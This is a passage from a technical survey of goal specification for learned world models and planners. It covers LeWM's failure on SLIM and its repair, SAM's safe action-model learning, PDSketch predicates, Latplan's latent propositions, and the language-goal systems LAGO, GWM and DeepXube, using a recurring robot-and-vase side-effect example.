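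The scenes have four levels of difficulty. On the easy level, the pusher only has to reach a zone. On the medium level, the pusher, object and zone lie in a line. The hard level shifts them sideways so the pusher has to steer, and the very hard level places them far apart. A trial succeeds if the pusher or the target object is close enough to the zone after 20 planning steps. The training data came from 10,000 episodes in which a simple program pushed objects around without any goal.

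With its usual planning horizon, LeWM succeeded on 98% of PushT trials. On SLIM, three separately trained copies of it succeeded on a total of 3 out of 1,200 trials. The SLIM scenes were solvable, since a scripted controller with access to the true positions completed every easy, medium and hard scene. It completed 28% of the very hard scenes when limited to 20 steps, and all of them when allowed 60.

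Strohm and colleagues then trained a small network to read positions from the latent states. On average, it missed the pusher by 163 pixels and the objects by 168, in a frame 512 pixels wide. Always guessing the average position would have missed by about 165. This failure doesn't prove that the latent states lacked position information, but other measurements were consistent with that. Different actions led to almost identical predictions, and over ten steps the predictions were about as bad as repeating the current latent state. Across 1,000 random action sequences, the planner's score varied by only 0.1% of its mean, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing among them.

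The goal picture passed through the same encoder, so even a perfect one didn't help. This resembles the merging of states in the proof, except that LeWM merged scenes that differed in almost everything the task depended on.

#### Why the objects disappeared

Strohm and colleagues' explanation is that little of the image responds to actions. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changed per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on PushT. A representation that ignores a few small objects makes only slightly worse predictions, so training does little to make the representation include them.

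They tested this by changing the simulator. Doubling the radius of the objects left the share of the frame that changed at 0.36%, because the pusher still rarely hit them, and LeWM failed all 400 trials. Lighter, less damped objects and a larger, faster pusher raised the share to 1.10% in one version, where the unmodified LeWM succeeded on 10% of trials, and to 1.65% in another, where it succeeded on 53%.

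This is good evidence that the response to actions matters more than the size of the objects. The link to training is less direct, because the researchers measured the share under random actions, whereas LeWM learned from a program that pushed objects on purpose. In that training data, at least one object moved in 67% of SLIM transitions, compared with 46% for the PushT block, so a lack of movement in SLIM doesn't explain the difference. Strohm and colleagues attribute it to how much of the frame a moving object changes.

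#### The repair and its controls

Their repair adds a small network that infers which action came between two consecutive latent states. During training, its errors also adjust the encoder, so the encoder has to keep the information that reveals the action. The researchers also train the network to recover the action from predicted latent states, then discard it before planning.

Across all SLIM trials, success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. The positions also became readable, with errors of 8.5 pixels for the pusher and 15.1 for the objects. Most of the successes were on the easy level, where the pusher moves only itself. On the medium level, the repaired model reached 24%, but a policy that ignored the goal and drove in one well-chosen direction reached 20%. The hard level gives better evidence of deliberate pushing, because success rose from 0.3% to 16% and the policy that ignored the goal never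 succeeded.

Applying the new training signal to the encoder alone raised success to 29.8%, whereas applying it to the predictor alone gave 1%. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that the extra network learned from wrong answers, success stayed at 0.2%. The improvement therefore came from teaching the encoder about actions, not from the extra parameters. A larger encoder, already trained by others on ordinary images and not trained further, reached only 16.3% with the repair.

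Strohm and colleagues also propose an easily computed warning sign, which is that a model's predictions vary little with the action. They measured this variation in 28 trained configurations, and every configuration below a threshold failed to plan. Success ranged from 1% to 83% above the threshold, so exceeding it doesn't show that a model is fit for planning. One larger encoder exceeded it but solved only 3.3% of trials.

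#### Goals in words

With the repaired model, the team could return to specifying goals in language. They trained another small network, the language-goal head, to turn the current scene and a sentence into a goal latent state. The planner used this state in place of one computed from a picture, and the world model stayed unchanged.

| Goal given to the planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
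|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, original LeWM | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Picture, repaired LeWM | 99% | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| One sentence, repaired LeWM | 84% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Three sentences in stages, repaired LeWM | 82% | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Three pictures in stages, repaired LeWM | 99% | 62% | 55% | 1% |

The head did respond to the words. When the researchers swapped the two zones, putting the wrong one where the target usually was, the pusher ended closer to the named zone in all 300 trials. A colour word that matched nothing in the scene cut overall success to 2.5%.

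The planner did poorly at pushing when it received a single sentence. It did better when it received three in turn: get behind the object, push it halfway, and bring it to the zone. The three sentences helped much less when they used nouns absent from the head's training data, with success falling to 9% on the medium level and 6% on the hard level.

Strohm and colleagues say the gap between sentences and pictures arises because a sentence describes many possible end states, while the planner needs one latent state. An incomplete goal, such as an instruction about the purple object, doesn't specify where the other objects should be, but the goal latent state can encode positions for all of them. The head fills in these missing details without showing them to the person.

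SLIM doesn't measure side effects. Its score counts only the pusher or the target object, so a run that shoves other objects out of the way can still succeed. LeWM's original failure was easy to notice because the model could hardly do anything. A model that tracked the pusher and the target but failed to track one fragile object would be more dangerous, because it would still score well.

The repair may not prevent that. It rewards information that reveals the robot's action, and a crack in a vase might reveal nothing about that action. The repair did recover the object positions, which the action doesn't determine, but Strohm and colleagues present this as an empirical finding and cite earlier theory showing that methods of this type can miss things the robot controls.

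### Learning only what the traces prove

Wrong predictions have a much stronger remedy, at least when the model has the right fluents. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a method whose plans are certain to work under stated assumptions. It extends the 2017 safe-learning paper's approach from individual fluents to predicates, so what the program learns from watching one truck also applies to other trucks.

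The learner, called SAM for Safe Action Model, works from traces of successful actions that somebody else has carried out. A literal is a fluent or its negation, such as "at-desk" or "not at-desk". At first SAM assumes that each action requires every possible literal and changes nothing. Such an action can never be used, because no state contains both a fluent and its negation. SAM then applies these rules to every observed action:

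- If a literal was false before the action, the action doesn't require it.
- If a literal was false after the action, it isn't an effect.
- If a literal was false before the action and true after it, it must be an effect.

In the desk errand, for example, suppose SAM has the three fluents and learns from two runs of drive-direct. In the first run, the vase was already broken when the robot set off.

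| Run | State before | State after | Preconditions SAM keeps | Effects SAM has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at-start, not at-desk, not vase-intact | not at-start, at-desk, not vase-intact | at-start, not at-desk, not vase-intact | not at-start, at-desk |
| 2 | at-start, not at-desk, vase-intact | not at-start, at-desk, not vase-intact | at-start, not at-desk | not at-start, at-desk, not vase-intact |

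After the first run, SAM hasn't learned that taking the direct route breaks the vase. But its model allows the action only when the vase is already broken, so the missing effect can't cause a wrong prediction. If the vase is intact, the planner has to take the detour, and if it has no traces of the detour, it finds no plan. From the second run, SAM learns the effect and drops the unnecessary precondition.

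#### Why the plans work

SAM removes a precondition only when the action has been observed to succeed without it, so it never removes a real one. Any action the learned model allows is therefore possible in reality.

SAM also adds an effect only if the change occurs in an observed transition, so every effect it has learned is real. It can still miss real effects. If an action makes literal l true but SAM hasn't learned this, then l was already true before every observed use of the action, since otherwise SAM would have learned the effect. SAM therefore never removed l from the action's preconditions. The learned model allows the action only in states where l is already true, so the missing effect doesn't make its predictions wrong.

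So whenever the learned model allows an action, the real action is possible and leads to the predicted state. Applying this to each step shows that the whole plan works. Juba and colleagues also prove that, for the version with individual fluents, no other safe model consistent with the same traces allows more plans, so a better algorithm couldn't safely relax SAM's restrictions without more evidence.

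#### How many traces it takes

This guarantee holds for any number of traces, even none, though without traces the planner can't do anything. More traces let it solve more problems. Let N be the number of ways to fill the slots of each predicate with the parameters of each action, added up over all predicates and actions. For each of these N combinations, the action's preconditions can include the fluent, its negation or neither, and so can its effects, which gives 3²ᴺ possible models.

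Call a model inadequate if it would rule out an action in more than a share ε of the traces from typical problems. The chance that such a model fits m random traces is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e⁻ᵐᵋ. Multiplying by the number of models bounds the chance that any inadequate model survives. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

Juba and colleagues give the example of a delivery domain with the predicates at(truck, location) and on(package, truck) and the actions moving, loading and unloading. Loading and unloading each allow one combination of arguments per predicate. Moving involves two locations, so it allows two combinations for at and none for on. The total, N, is 6. With ε and δ both set to 5%, the bound is 20 × (12 ln 3 + ln 20), or 324 traces. With 95% probability, a model learned from that many traces can solve at least 95% of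 problems of the kind it was trained on. The bound covers the worst case, and in tests on twelve competition domains SAM needed at most two traces to recover the real model.

A larger vocabulary raises the bound. Adding the predicate intact(package) to the delivery domain would raise N to 8 and the bound to 412 traces. Extra fluents can also make the model more restrictive. If the lights were on in every trace, SAM would keep "lights on" as a precondition for driving, and the robot would not drive in the dark.

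#### What the guarantee covers

Juba and colleagues assume that an action has the same effects every time, whatever the circumstances, and that the learner sees every fluent correctly. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Their basic version also assumes that each of an action's parameters refers to a different object. An extended version removes this restriction but can create exponentially many extra actions.

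Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers the value of every fluent in the vocabulary after every step of a plan, including fluents the goal doesn't mention. If vase-intact is one of them, the predicted final state correctly shows whether the vase survives.

The guarantee doesn't stop the planner from breaking the vase. After the second run in the table, SAM has an accurate model in which driving direct destroys the vase, and a planner with the goal {at-desk} will take that route. The less complete model from the first run would have ruled it out. "Safe" here means that a plan has the effects the model predicts, whether or not anyone wants them.

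The guarantee also doesn't cover anything outside the vocabulary. In the two-fluent model, SAM can learn drive-direct perfectly as far as those fluents go, from traces in which a vase breaks every time, and the learned action will not include the breakage.

A missing fluent can also make predictions about other fluents wrong, so the wrong prediction from the previous section can occur even with SAM. Suppose the vocabulary includes vase-intact but no fluent for the vase's location, and the vase stood on a shelf in every trace. If somebody then puts the vase in the robot's path, the model state doesn't change, and the planner still predicts that the vase will stay intact.

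The proof hasn't failed here, because the situation violates one of its assumptions. For an action a to have fixed effects in the model, any two merged world states must still match after it:

if φ(w₁) = φ(w₂), then φ(a(w₁)) = φ(a(w₂))

The vase on the shelf and the vase in the path violate this rule. If the traces had included both cases, SAM's rules would have contradicted each other, one requiring breaking the vase to be an effect and another ruling it out. Such a contradiction is a sign of a missing fluent or a faulty sensor, but it doesn't appear when the traces include only one of the two cases.

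### Effects with conditions and facts out of sight

Adding the fluent vase-in-path would separate the two cases, but driving direct would then have a conditional effect, which SAM excludes. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* that learning a useful safe model with such effects may take exponentially many traces, roughly because an effect might depend on any combination of other fluents, and a cautious learner can't rule out a combination it hasn't seen. They identify assumptions that make the problem manageable, and their method, Conditional-SAM, solved most test problems in most of the domains they tried.

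Caution reduced performance more in the 2026 comparison by Jewett and colleagues, who gave each method only 100 actions of experience per trial. Conditional-SAM received demonstrations from a planner that knew the true model, and the researchers limited conditions to three fluents. It solved all the test problems in a satellite domain, but only 10% in CityCar and none in Nurikabe, two domains from a planning competition. Their own method, OHCAM, solved 96% in the satellite domain, 70% in CityCar and 96% in Nurikabe. Jewett and colleagues explain that Conditional-SAM needs more than 100 actions of experience before it will drop a condition.

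OHCAM achieves this by returning the most probable model, with no guarantee that its plans will work. It also tolerates sensor errors, which undermine SAM's proof because a single false reading can make an action appear to have succeeded without something it needs. However, OHCAM learns by trying actions itself, so a robot using it might have to break a vase to learn that its actions can break one. SAM can learn from traces that others have recorded.

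To explain effects on other objects, such as the can that falls off the plate, OHCAM also assumes that a relationship in the model connects the affected object to the action. If a vase fell because the wiping shook a shelf, and no predicate connected the shelf to the plate, there would be no correct condition for OHCAM to find.

*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) also drops the assumption that the learner sees everything. Its method tracks every combination of action model and current state that fits the observations so far. The method stays exact when some fluents are hidden and runs in polynomial time in certain cases, for example when every action in the data succeeds and none has conditional effects.

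Models learned from images are estimates. Kikaj and colleagues tested their 2026 system, NeSyAM, on six domains with a total of 90 true preconditions and effects. It recovered all 90 from complete images and an average of 88 when they covered random parts of the images. The previous best system, ROSAME-I, fell from 87 to 61. But NeSyAM often added false preconditions or effects. Also counting unrelated pairs of actions and predicates, it classified only 118 of 191 correctly from complete images, compared with 183 for ROSAME-I.

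Kikaj and colleagues attribute these errors to a limit of learning from successful actions. If a fact was true before and after every execution of an action, the traces can't show whether the action needed it. SAM always keeps such a fact as a precondition, which may rule out a good plan but can't produce a false prediction. NeSyAM has no such rule, and when it learns an effect that the action doesn't have, the planner predicts the wrong state.

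A hidden fluent is also a much milder problem than a missing one. When the robot's gripper is outside the picture, NeSyAM can still infer from later images that the gripper was holding block A, but only because people supplied the predicate "holding".

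## Symbols and latent states whose meaning the goal specifier does not know

The familiar name of a predicate such as "holding" doesn't determine when the predicate is true. If a neural network computes its truth value, the person who states the goal has to guess which states the network classifies as "holding". Other models have only numbered bits or latent states, with no familiar names.

In these cases, the model distinguishes the situations the person cares about, unlike when a fluent is missing. Some goal over the model's states would therefore express what the person wants, but they can't tell which one.

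### Where "small" begins

Suppose a parent wants a robot to clear a nursery floor of anything the baby could choke on, which they take to mean anything less than 4 cm across. The robot's model has a predicate small(x), so the parent writes the goal "no small object is on the floor". The logic is right, but the network that evaluates small(x) was trained mostly on beads and buttons, and it rarely classifies anything wider than 2 cm as small. The robot picks up a 1 cm bead, leaves a 3 cm marble, and stops because the goal holds according to its model.

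Such networks usually return a score between 0 and 1, so the planner needs rules for combining scores. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *PDSketch*, use simple ones. "Not p" scores 1 − p, "p and q" scores the lower of the two values, and "for every object" scores the lowest value over all objects. The parent's goal therefore scores

minₓ [1 − min(small(x), on-floor(x))]

With invented scores, the calculation looks like this after the robot has removed the bead:

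| Object | small | on-floor | 1 − min(small, on-floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bead, 1 cm | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Marble, 3 cm | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Ball, 20 cm | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The whole goal scores 0.70, the lowest value in the last column. A planner that accepts any score above 0.5 has finished. Removing the marble as well would raise the score to 0.98, but the planner would include the extra actions this takes only if the cut-off were higher, say 0.8. The cut-off is therefore part of what the goal means, although the parent didn't write it and may not know it exists.

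A network that classified more parcels as "small" would fix the problem with this goal but cause problems with others. If the goal is that a small parcel is on a glass shelf, the looser boundary could let the robot put a heavy parcel on the glass. No boundary is cautious for every goal, because its effect depends on how the goal uses the predicate.

Planning can also turn rare errors into likely ones. The goal about the shelf lets the planner choose the parcel. Suppose the network wrongly classifies 2% of large parcels as small, and its errors are independent. In a room with 50 large parcels, the chance that it misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If that parcel is nearest to the shelf, the shortest plan uses it.

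### How PDSketch learns a predicate

PDSketch is a language for writing partial planning models. A programmer specifies what each predicate and action depends on, and neural networks learn the details. A person can then state goals in first-order logic, such as Mao and colleagues' example that all the apples are in a blue bowl.

The predicate is-yellow uses two networks. The first turns a cropped picture of an object into a list of numbers called color, and the second turns that list into a score. The training data are recordings of states and actions. Each recording comes with a goal, and every state in it is labeled by whether the goal held there. Training reduces the sum of two errors, one in judging whether the goal holds and one in predicting the next latent state.

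Each label applies to a whole goal, so nobody has to mark individual objects as yellow. This saves work, but a predicate can learn the wrong meaning. Suppose every training goal that mentions "yellow" also mentions "small". A large yellow block must then make the goal false. Since "and" takes the lower score, the goal scores low if either predicate does. The network for is-yellow could therefore learn to reject large blocks and still match every training label. The mistake would appear only when somebody asked for a yellow object of any size.

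The programmer's structure offers some protection, because is-yellow receives only the color list. But that list comes from a network whose input is the whole cropped picture, so it could also describe the object's shape. The action descriptions limit this a little. In the example domain, moving an object can change its pose and wetness but not its color, so a color list that tracked the pose would lead to wrong predictions. A list that tracked the shape would not be caught this way, since moving a block doesn't change its shape.

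Mao and colleagues tested PDSketch in a grid world and a simulated painting workshop, and report strong generalization to goals that were not in the training data. But a new goal may depend on a part of the boundary that no training label tested. Someone who writes such a goal has to trust that the labelers would have put that part of the boundary in the same place. They also have to trust the score on predicted states, because the planner evaluates the goal on a predicted latent state, before any real photograph of the outcome exists.

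### Latplan's numbered propositions

PDSketch at least gives the person a word to start from, whereas Latplan's symbols have only numbers. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021), Latplan learns from pairs of pictures showing a scene before and after an action, with no labels for the objects, actions or states. It then produces a PDDL file that an ordinary planner can read. In a sliding-tile puzzle example, the file has 200 propositions, named z0 to z199, and fewer than 400 actions.

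#### From pictures to a PDDL file

*Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* (Asai and Muise, 2020) explains how an earlier version works. First, a network called an autoencoder learns to compress pictures. Its encoder turns a picture into a string of bits, and its decoder redraws the picture from those bits. Training reduces the difference between the original and the redrawn picture. Each bit then serves as a proposition.

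Next, Latplan has to find the actions. Another network sorts the observed transitions into a limited number of groups, and each group becomes an action. In STRIPS, an action's effects can't depend on the current state, but an unrestricted network could learn effects that do. Asai and Muise therefore compute each bit of the next state by a fixed rule:

next bit = 1 if m(current bit) + e > 0, and 0 otherwise

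The function m is increasing, and e depends only on the action and on which bit it is. Suppose the action turns the bit from 0 to 1 in at least one transition. Then m(0) + e is greater than 0, and because m is increasing, so is m(1) + e. The action therefore leaves the bit true whatever it was before, so the bit belongs on the action's add list. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the delete list.

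Asai and Muise treat a bit as a precondition of an action if it had the same value before every observed use of that action. SAM, the safe learner from the previous section, follows the same rule. But SAM's guarantee assumes that the learner is given the correct value of every fluent and the identity of each action, and Latplan has to infer both. The 2021 version of Latplan learns preconditions with a second network of the same form that predicts backwards in time.

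The resulting file is valid PDDL, but a person can't understand it. For instance, action a1 requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, and makes z60 true and z87 false, along with many similar conditions.

Latplan solves a problem by encoding a picture of the start and a picture of the goal as bit strings. The planner finds a path between the two strings, and the decoder turns each state on the path back into a picture. Latplan found an optimal 14-step solution to a 15-puzzle this way. Asai and Muise check the decoded plans with programs written for each puzzle, because they cannot directly verify the learned representation.

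The redrawn pictures also let the goal specifier see the plan before anything moves. But they can show only what the bits contain. If no bit records whether a vase is cracked, the decoder may draw an undamaged vase in every frame.

#### Why nobody can write a goal over the bits

Anyone could type a goal such as {z3, z150}. The trouble is knowing which scenes it describes.

Training doesn't fix what each bit's number means. Swapping z3 and z150 throughout the file, the encoder and the decoder would leave the redrawn pictures and the plans unchanged. So would swapping true and false for any bit. Two training runs can therefore give the same number to unrelated features, and a goal that worked with one model may be meaningless with the next.

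A human concept also needn't correspond to a single bit. Suppose the vase is intact exactly when z12 and z80 have the same value. The two bits contain the information, but a classical goal is a list of propositions that must all hold, and no such list can express "the same value". A list that requires both bits to be true excludes half of the acceptable combinations. A planner that supports "or" could accept the goal "both true or both false", if the person somehow knew the rule.

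The goal specifier could try to discover what the bits mean by changing them and looking at the redrawn pictures. But 200 bits allow 2²⁰⁰ combinations, many of which may match no real scene, and the effect of changing one bit can depend on the others. The next section covers ontology identification, which means finding a function of a model's internal code that matches a human concept.

#### Symbols that flicker

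If the goal is given as a picture, the specifier doesn't need to know what the bits mean, because the encoder supplies them. But the picture still has to produce the right bits. Asai and colleagues identify a symbol stability problem, which arises when a program ties propositions to pictures. A proposition is unstable if its value can change when nothing relevant in the scene has changed, for example because of noise in the photograph. The same situation then has several codes, which the planner treats as different states.

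Wrong bits are especially a problem for goals, because an encoded goal picture specifies all 200 bits. If each bit independently had a 1% chance of taking the wrong value, the picture would receive exactly its usual code only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. With a 0.1% chance per bit, it would do so 82% of the time. A single wrong bit may leave the planner searching for a state that it can't reach or that matches a slightly different scene. One remedy, proposed by Asai and Kajino in 2019, is to train the network to keep bits false unless making them true helps to redraw the picture.

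#### One goal state only

Asai and colleagues list as a limitation that Latplan handles only tasks with a single goal state. In the 8-puzzle, which has eight tiles and a gap in a three-by-three frame, a person may want tiles 1, 2 and 3 in order in the top row and not care about the rest. From any start, 360 reachable arrangements meet this goal. A Latplan user has to pick one of them, produce a picture of it, and accept a plan that also puts the other tiles where the picture shows them. The user could instead run the planner once for each arrangement and keep the shortest plan, but would then need to make all 360 pictures.

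This is the opposite of the incomplete goal. An encoded picture gives every fluent a value, so only one state matches it.

### What a picture asks for

A picture specifies everything the camera sees, whether or not the person cares about it. Suppose someone photographs the robot at the desk beside an intact vase, with a cup on the desk, and a colleague later takes the cup to the kitchen. If the planner has to match the photograph, the robot must fetch the cup, even though the person only wanted the robot at the desk and the vase unbroken. The person can't leave the cup unspecified, because a photograph shows the desk either with the cup or without it.

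The photograph shows nothing outside the frame, so a second vase behind the desk could be whole or broken. Some facts, such as whether a door is locked or a battery is full, don't appear in photographs at all. Others appear but are lost in encoding, as nearly everything in the SLIM scenes was before the repair. Like any goal about the final state, a photograph also doesn't cover what happens before that state is reached.

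Producing the picture is also a problem. Unless the person can edit an image convincingly, someone has to create the desired state and photograph it before the robot can start. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner of this kind, needs two extra pictures of intermediate stages for a single pick-and-place task, and switches between them on a fixed schedule.

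### How latent distance weighs the differences

Often no available plan reproduces the picture exactly. Latplan's planner would then report failure. Planners that use distance in latent space instead choose the plan whose outcome comes closest, which means weighing one kind of mismatch against another.

Suppose a latent state has just two numbers. The first is the robot's distance in metres from its position in the goal picture. The second is 0 if the vase is whole and w if it is broken. The goal picture shows the robot in place and the vase whole, so its code is (0, 0). Within the time allowed, the detour leaves the robot 20 cm short of its goal position. The direct route gets it within 5 cm but breaks the vase.

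| Plan | Code | Distance to goal if w = 0.1 | Distance to goal if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Direct | (0.05, w) | √(0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.11 | √(0.05² + 0.3²) = 0.30 |

With w = 0.1, the planner takes the direct route and the robot breaks the vase, but with w = 0.3 it takes the detour. The planner switches routes at w = √(0.20² − 0.05²), or about 0.19.

Both encoders distinguish a broken vase from a whole one perfectly, so a test that reads the vase's condition from the latent state would succeed with either and wouldn't reveal which one leads to broken vases. The encoders differ in how much weight they give the vase's condition relative to distance from the pictured position. With w = 0.1, a broken vase counts exactly as much as stopping 10 cm from that position. The person didn't choose this weighting, and nobody else chose it deliberately. The person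 can't correct it with a better photograph, because theirs already shows the vase intact.

In a real latent state with thousands of numbers, an object's size on camera is probably one influence on how much it counts in the comparison with the goal. Some planners divide the picture into patches, describe each patch by a list of numbers, and average the squared differences between the predicted state and the goal. If the vase covers 2 of 256 patches and the other patches match the goal, the average is only 1/128 of the mean squared difference in those two patches. To the extent that each list describes only its own patch, a vase across the room therefore counts for less than the same vase near the camera.

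### LAGO: from a sentence to a series of latent states

A person who can state a goal in words does not need to supply a photograph of it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a world model that turns an instruction into several intermediate goals, each a latent state. LAGO uses an existing image network, unchanged, as its encoder.

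#### How it works

LAGO uses one prediction network in two ways. If it receives the current latent state and an action, it predicts the next latent state. If it receives the current latent state, an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent state when the task is that far along. To learn the second use, it trains on recorded demonstrations with a sentence attached. From a demonstration with G frames, numbered from 0, training takes an earlier frame j and a later frame k, and sets

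ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j)

In a demonstration of 21 frames, for example, frame 12 is halfway from frame 4 to the end, so ρ = 8/16 = 0.5. The network learns to predict the latent state of frame 12 from frame 4, the sentence and the number 0.5.

At every planning step, LAGO predicts five new subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It then samples and refines sequences of ten actions, much as the LeWM planner in the previous section does. A sequence scores well if it passes close to the subgoals at some point, so it doesn't have to follow a straight line between them.

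#### Words against pictures

The clearest test is Kingdom, a grid world that Barbeau and colleagues built. A knight has to reach a place such as the square to the left of the dragon. The layout changes every time, and stepping into water ends the attempt. The next table gives success rates by path length. DINO-WM and Temporal Straightening are planners that take an image of the final state as their goal.

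| Planner and goal | 2 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, final picture | 97% | 29% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal Straightening, final picture | 98% | 78% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| LAGO, instruction | 100% | 97% | 84% | 39% | 8% |
| DINO-WM, correct subgoal pictures | 100% | 100% | 88% | 46% | 15% |
| LAGO, correct subgoal pictures | 100% | 100% | 98% | 76% | 39% |

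LAGO does far better than the planners given only a final picture. But DINO-WM does slightly better than LAGO when given correct pictures of the intermediate stages, which a program drew along the shortest path. When Barbeau and colleagues limited LAGO to a single subgoal, it failed every ten-step trial. So the advantage seems to come mainly from having subgoals, and with language nobody has to draw them. With SLIM, one picture worked better than one sentence.

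The result on a simulated robot arm is similar but weaker. At the middle of five distances, LAGO moved a cube to its target in 55% of trials, against 3% for DINO-WM. At the two longest distances, a program that imitated the demonstrations succeeded more often than LAGO, in 45% of trials against 29% and in 40% against 11%.

#### What fills in the unstated part

An instruction to go to the desk does not mention the vase, but each of LAGO's subgoals describes the whole scene, and the details missing from the instruction come from the demonstrations. If the demonstrators always walked round vases, the predicted subgoals will tend to include an intact vase, which gives the vase some protection that the instruction did not request. If the demonstrators were careless, the subgoals will reflect that carelessness.

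Mixed habits also cause a problem for LAGO because it trains by reducing squared error, which is lowest when it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If half the demonstrations that start from similar scenes end with a cup on the left of the desk and half with it on the right, the prediction with the lowest error is midway between the codes for those two outcomes. That point may match no real scene, or it may resemble one that nobody wanted.

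The person also has to trust that their wording works. Barbeau and colleagues trained LAGO on LIBERO-90, a collection of household robot tasks, and tested it with 289 rewordings of 18 of the instructions. They checked whether the predicted final latent state was closer to the real end of the right task than to about eight alternatives from the same scene. Accuracy was 100% with the original wording, 93% with close paraphrases, such as "place" for "put", and 57% with the most distant ones, such as telling the robot to rest an espresso pot on the burner instead of putting a moka pot on the stove. Chance would give about 12%.

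Adding 310,000 captioned video clips to the training data raised the accuracy on distant paraphrases to 76%, and a model about four times as large reached 87%. But LAGO predicts subgoals just as readily for the instructions it still misinterprets, so users get no warning of the error.

### Grounded World Model: comparing a predicted future with a sentence

LAGO needs demonstrations with sentences attached. Li and colleagues avoid this requirement by starting from a network that others had trained to find videos matching a text. The network turns a video or a sentence into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, so that the embeddings of a video and a good description of it point in similar directions.

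Their Grounded World Model (GWM) adds a network that predicts what a video would show. For each candidate movement, the system draws the robot's future positions on a black background and combines these frames with the current camera picture. GWM then predicts the latent state that the video network would compute for the real future, including how the objects respond. The unchanged last stage of the video network turns this prediction into an embedding v. It also turns the instruction, together with the current picture, into an embedding u. The cost of the movement is

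C = −v · u

Since both vectors have length 1, v · u is the cosine of the angle between them. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest cost.

#### What the tests found

In the simulated WISER test, a robot must put one of four cubes on one of three printed images. The instructions refer to the cube and the image indirectly, and choosing correctly requires general knowledge about things like food, animals and landmarks. Li and colleagues kept the same twelve movements in training and testing but changed the images, the descriptions and the cube colours. GWM completed 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks, with 288 tasks in each set. The same demonstrations were used to train ten robot policies that turn pictures and instructions directly into actions. Their average success rate fell from 90% on the training tasks to 22% on the test tasks, mostly because they chose the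 wrong cube or image.

Success on the test tasks was 93% when recordings of what really happened replaced GWM's predictions. So poor prediction caused a few of the failures, and the rest occurred even with perfect knowledge of the future, because the video network matched the sentence to the wrong outcome. The quality of the matching depends heavily on the network. In the same test, a smaller version of the network succeeded 33% of the time, and a different network never succeeded.

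Another simulated test compared goals in words with goals in pictures on 14 pick-and-place tasks, with five trials each. GWM, which received its goals in words, completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, which received a picture of a successful outcome and chose from the same candidate movements, completed 25.

The detailed results make this weak evidence about how well a picture can specify a goal. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in every trial where the right object was the bowl or the right destination was the green bin, and it failed every other trial. It would have got the same score by always choosing the bowl and the green bin, whatever the goal picture showed. That suggests a failure of this one model, which could hardly tell the options apart in this scene. Li and colleagues also tested only one scene with one layout, picked the camera view after inspecting two, and caution against assuming that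 the percentage margins would transfer to other settings.

On a real robot arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, while a system that relies on a large commercial model to identify objects completed 52.

#### What the person has to trust

With GWM, the person writes an ordinary sentence and can't see how the system has interpreted it. The scores are of little use for checking this because they differ so little. When the instruction was to pick up the object between the cube and the banana, the correct object, the bowl, scored 0.015 higher than the next-best object on a scale from −1 to 1. When the scene was viewed from the opposite side, where the banana was small and in shadow, the system was asked for the yellow object and chose the wrong one in all five trials, by a margin of 0.002. In WISER, splitting each instruction into a picking part and a placing part raised success from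 73% to 87%.

The planner ranks the candidates but doesn't check whether the best one is good enough, so if every candidate breaks the vase, it still picks one. In the picking tasks, the instruction determines only which object the robot goes for. A separate network then chooses the grasp, and a conventional motion planner prevents collisions. Only this motion planner keeps the arm from hitting a vase, and it doesn't use the instruction.

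GWM might still provide some protection against side effects. A video of a robot fetching a cup and smashing a vase is arguably a poor match for "pick up the cup", so GWM could penalize the smash. In one relevant experiment, Li and colleagues asked the robot 300 times to push one of three cubes with a narrow fingertip. It moved the named cube at least 3 cm in 153 trials and never moved another. But each push was a single straight slide from a point between the cubes, so the robot had little chance to disturb the others by accident.

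### Goals written in logic

A person who wants more control than a sentence offers can write the goal as a logic program. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) supports this with answer set programming, in which a person writes rules and a program called a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy all of them. This makes it easy to write "the robot is at the desk and no vase is broken", however many vases there are. It is also easy to write "these three tiles are in the top row", a goal that Latplan can't accept.

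Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal introduced the method in 2024. The solver turns the rules into sets of concrete facts, each enough to satisfy the goal, and the planner then searches for a state in which every fact in one of these sets is true. They tested it on Rubik's cube, sliding-tile puzzles and Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and reached new kinds of goals without retraining the network.

The person specifying the goal doesn't need to know any state that satisfies it. As Agostinelli notes, a chemist can ask for a molecule with certain properties without knowing whether such a molecule exists. The chemist couldn't make this request with a goal picture, because making one requires knowing what the result looks like.

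DeepXube puts learning in a different place from LAGO and GWM. A programmer writes the code that computes the result of each action and the code that tests whether a state satisfies the goal. The neural network only estimates h(s, g), the cost of getting from state s to goal g. During training, its target is 0 if s satisfies g, and otherwise

min over actions a of [cost of a + h(next state, g)]

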